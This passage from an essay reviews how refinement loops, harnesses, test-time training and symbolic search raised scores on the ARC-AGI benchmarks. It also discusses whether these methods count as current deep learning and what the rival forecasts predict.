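A refinement loop improves a candidate solution without changing the network. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Jeremy Berman describes a version in which the candidates are instructions in English. Berman had earlier used Python programs, but found many ARC-AGI-2 rules too awkward to express as code.

For the rectangle puzzle, the loop might start with a language model writing several sets of instructions, including "turn the leftmost rectangle red" and "turn the tallest rectangle red". A second model, which sees only the instructions, applies each set to the example inputs. "Leftmost" gets the first example right and the second wrong. "Tallest" fails only on the third. The loop keeps the better candidate and asks for new versions of it, one of which is "turn the rectangle with the most cells red". That reproduces all three examples, so the system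 applies it to the test input.

The examples are an imperfect check, because a program can reproduce every demonstration and still be wrong about the test grid. A program that relies on "largest", for example, could fail if the test contained two rectangles with the same number of cells. Nguyen and Trinh found that a program passing this check still gave a second answer that was usually right.

Such loops can raise scores a great deal, but they also raise costs. A company called Poetiq built one around Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. ARC Prize (2025) found that it raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize also noted that the underlying model must already have knowledge of the domain, because a loop can only select among ideas that the model produces.

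Part of the gain from a clever procedure may come from using time well. Nguyen and Trinh started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model that scored 26.81% on the hidden puzzles within the competition's time limit, which allows about 62,000 tokens per test grid on the permitted hardware. They gave every grid one long attempt before giving any a second, had the model write a Python program after each answer, and checked the program against the examples. The score rose to 44.03%, mostly because of these changes rather than the extra training they also gave the model. But the original model scores 42.36% with no time limit, so the procedure mainly recovered the points lost to the limit.

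Refinement can also take place inside a network. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 prize for best paper, has 7 million weights. It starts with a guess at the output grid and corrects it in up to 16 passes through the same network. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects came second in the 2025 competition with a larger network based on a similar idea. They trained a language model to fill in blanks anywhere in a grid, then had it revise its guesses repeatedly.

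Reasoning models do something similar in words. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the ordinary version of Gemini 3 reached the solution with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think, the version built for longer thought, used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues interpret this reasoning as a program in natural language, which the model revises as it notices mistakes. If so, language models already do a form of the program search that Chollet had asked for, and their developers achieved this by training the same kind of network with RL.

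### How much should engineers build in?

The 2026 competition winners disagree in practice about how much structure a system needs. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December, after winning its mid-year prize with a system called the Duck. According to ARC Prize, the Duck turns the state of a game into Python variables and lets a language model with 27 billion weights write and run code. The model receives the screen as an image or as raw characters, tries an action, reads the result and continues. The team found that specially made tools reduced the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better. The team credits most of its gains to better base models and the use of images.

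The third-placed system in that mid-year contest had many optional components, including one for choosing between candidate actions. Its best run had all of them switched off. This is consistent with Sutton's argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which benefit from more computation eventually beat methods into which researchers build their own knowledge.

But structure can also help a lot. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a language model treat each game like a physics experiment. The model first decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts what each action will do, tests it against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it when a prediction is wrong. Once the program fits,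 the model can use it to plan without making real moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it, using the same weights. The comparison somewhat favours Schema, because the team used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game with a score under 80 and kept the better result, and because engineers can study the public games in advance. Neither advantage could explain more than part of such a large difference.

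Schema is hard to assign to one of the camps. It has a world model that predicts the effects of actions, as LeCun recommends. But that model is a program, as Chollet recommends, and it is made of explicit symbols, as Marcus recommends. An unmodified language model writes the program.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing its own rules and shorthand for these games with a harness that did little more than preserve its reasoning. ARC Prize had predicted in 2025 that developers would eventually build general refinement methods into their commercial systems. When this happens, engineers no longer have to prescribe a method they found useful, because the model has learned it in training. The winning paper of 2026 suggests that a record of past play may be worth keeping outside the model. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done in a game, and let it search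 the record with code.

### A system with no network

Another question is how well symbolic methods work without any learning from data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program for ARC puzzles that contains no neural network. It uses an evolutionary search, changing promising candidates and keeping the better ones, to find a short program that reproduces the examples. Hand-written pattern-matchers detect features such as symmetry or movement to guide where the search starts.

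AlexNot favours programs that compress the examples. A 10 × 10 grid with ten possible colours takes about 332 bits to store cell by cell, so three output grids take almost 1,000. A program that stored them this way would be at least that long and would be no use on the test input. If a rule such as "turn the rectangle with the most cells red" takes 60 bits, it is a much better explanation. CompressARC relies on the same principle, but it shortens the description by adjusting a network's weights, whereas AlexNot edits a program.

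AlexNot solves 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), close to the 12.64% that the third-placed entry of 2025 scored on the private puzzles. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035, more than 5,000 times less than the 2025 winner's cost. AlexNot's solutions are also readable, so a person can see which rule it found.

AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, so Case and Danger could run it alongside the NVARC network within the time limit. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, and they conclude that neural and symbolic methods together beat either alone. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC network repeatedly and got an average of 28.96%. The combination scored 2.6 points higher, about three puzzles out of 120, and identical runs of NVARC vary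 with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

AlexNot is better evidence about the test, because if a short search with a few hand-written hints can solve 16 puzzles, solving them is little evidence that a network has human-like understanding. Chollet's distinction between a system's generalisation and its developers' also applies here, because Case and Danger chose the hints knowing what ARC puzzles are like. They have since used the same approach to recover known equations in physics, biology and business from noisy measurements, which suggests the search method is not limited to coloured grids. They do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

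### Making an unfamiliar task look familiar

Test-time training and refinement loops adapt to a new task, while another approach changes the task itself. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, published in November 2026, Alex Zhang, Souradip Chakraborty and Omar Khattab of MIT argue that a harness can split an unfamiliar problem into language-model calls that each look familiar. They describe these calls as locally in-distribution.

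Suppose a model has to find the most common kind of message in a file of 5,000. An ordinary agent reads the file into its context, which accumulates everything it has read and done until the input no longer resembles anything from training. A recursive harness keeps the file outside the model's context. The main model sees only the question and a description of the file, and writes a short program that splits the file into 100 batches of 50 messages. The program sends each batch to a fresh copy of the model for labelling, then counts the labels. Each copy reads only 50 messages, and a file ten times as long just needs more batches.

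Splitting a long task into short pieces can greatly improve accuracy under Raju and Netrapalli's formula for accumulated noise. In the earlier example with a noise rate of 0.0001, a model got 6% of tasks right at length 400 and 98% at length 50. If a program can split the long task into eight independent pieces of length 50 and join the results without error, the chance that all eight are right is about 86%.

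The MIT researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, on short versions of six kinds of task, with and without various harnesses. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and the test texts up to 4 million. With the recursive harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones throughout training. The model without a harness often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones, so choosing by training scores alone would have meant picking the wrong system.

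Writing programs was enough for some tasks, such as following links through a large graph, because the same code works at any length. For tasks that required reading and judging the pieces, the model also needed to call copies of itself from within the program. Another harness also offered helpers, but its model learned habits that worked on short texts and failed on long ones, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

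The same approach worked in new domains. A model that had practised sorting questions by type could then check a much longer collection of messages for spam. One that had practised finding documents in a similar style among 300 got better at finding analogous mathematics problems. In the third experiment, the model practised on opinions on Twitter and then worked on mistakes in the transcripts of language models. The recursive harness did best in all three experiments.

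The researchers chose these pairs because the same way of splitting the task works in both domains, so the new domain had unfamiliar content but a familiar structure. Three pairs and one base model are also a small sample. A harder problem is that the researchers count a call as locally in-distribution, or familiar, if the model can solve it reliably, and they did not trace whether anything like it had appeared in training. By that definition, any task that splits into reliably solvable pieces has familiar pieces. The finding that splitting helps does not depend on the definition, but it can't confirm the theory that generalisation always depends on familiar parts.

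Some problems cannot be divided in this way. The whole difficulty of the quintic equation in OMEGA is finding the right substitution, so dividing the problem among many copies of a model helps only if one of them finds it.

### Does this still count as current deep learning?

People who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about whether new methods are needed, because they define current deep learning differently. Chollet was right if the term means only a network with fixed weights that answers directly, since raising the scores on his puzzles took long reasoning, search, test-time training and code. If the term also covers these additions, the sceptics were wrong, because systems built this way now learn small unfamiliar games more efficiently than the median person.

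The broad definition of "current methods" seems more useful for predicting what AI will be able to do, since the systems companies sell already combine a network with code and memory. But if every successful addition is counted as a current method after the fact, the claim that current methods suffice can never be proved wrong, so its defenders also have to say in advance which components count.

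The systems also differ in how much of the method for the new domain people supplied. In AlexNot, people wrote the hints. In Schema, they prescribed the procedure, but the model discovered each game's rules. GPT-6 Astra came up with its own notation as well. The more of the method a system supplies itself, the less it matters whether one calls its program a symbolic addition or a product of the network. Marcus and Chollet could fairly say that explicit rules were necessary, and researchers at the laboratories could reply that a network can learn to write them.

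### Predictions that still differ

Some of the disagreement survives any choice of definition, because the camps expect different things to happen.

One of Chollet's forecasts has already been tested. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 was now mostly a matter of engineering, but that reaching it efficiently would take new science. Eleven months later, four teams passed 85% on the competition's limited hardware, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Yi-Chia Chen's system ran offline. The gap in efficiency closed about as fast as the gap in accuracy. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Chollet could count these as the new ideas he had in mind, but competitors were already using them in 2025.

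The next test will be ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027. If its designers are right about an invention gap, models will explore and plan well in it but be unable to produce the new idea that each task requires. A low score at launch would be weak evidence of such a gap, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started very low and then rose quickly. The evidence would be stronger if scores stayed low for a year or two while the same models kept improving at everything else, or if scores rose only for systems trained on similar tasks.

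Sutskever and Sutton predict that, without new methods, language models will not keep learning on the job as people do. A new employee improves over months and retains what they learn, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Amodei has suggested that broad training and a long context may be enough without further changes to the weights. An employer could test this by giving a model and several newcomers the same unfamiliar job for six months, letting the model keep any notes it writes, and comparing how much each improves. If the model stopped improving after a few weeks while the people kept learning, Sutton's case would be much stronger.

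LeCun expects systems trained mainly on text to remain poor at handling the physical world, however large they become. The robots tested in ATOM-Bench completed only about a sixth of combined tasks, which fits his prediction so far. The result also fits Amodei's view, since robots have had nothing like the broad training that language models get. A company could test the two views by collecting a very large and varied set of robot data and training an ordinary network on it. LeCun would expect the robot to keep failing in unfamiliar kitchens until it had a world model to plan with, while Amodei would expect the failures to become rare.
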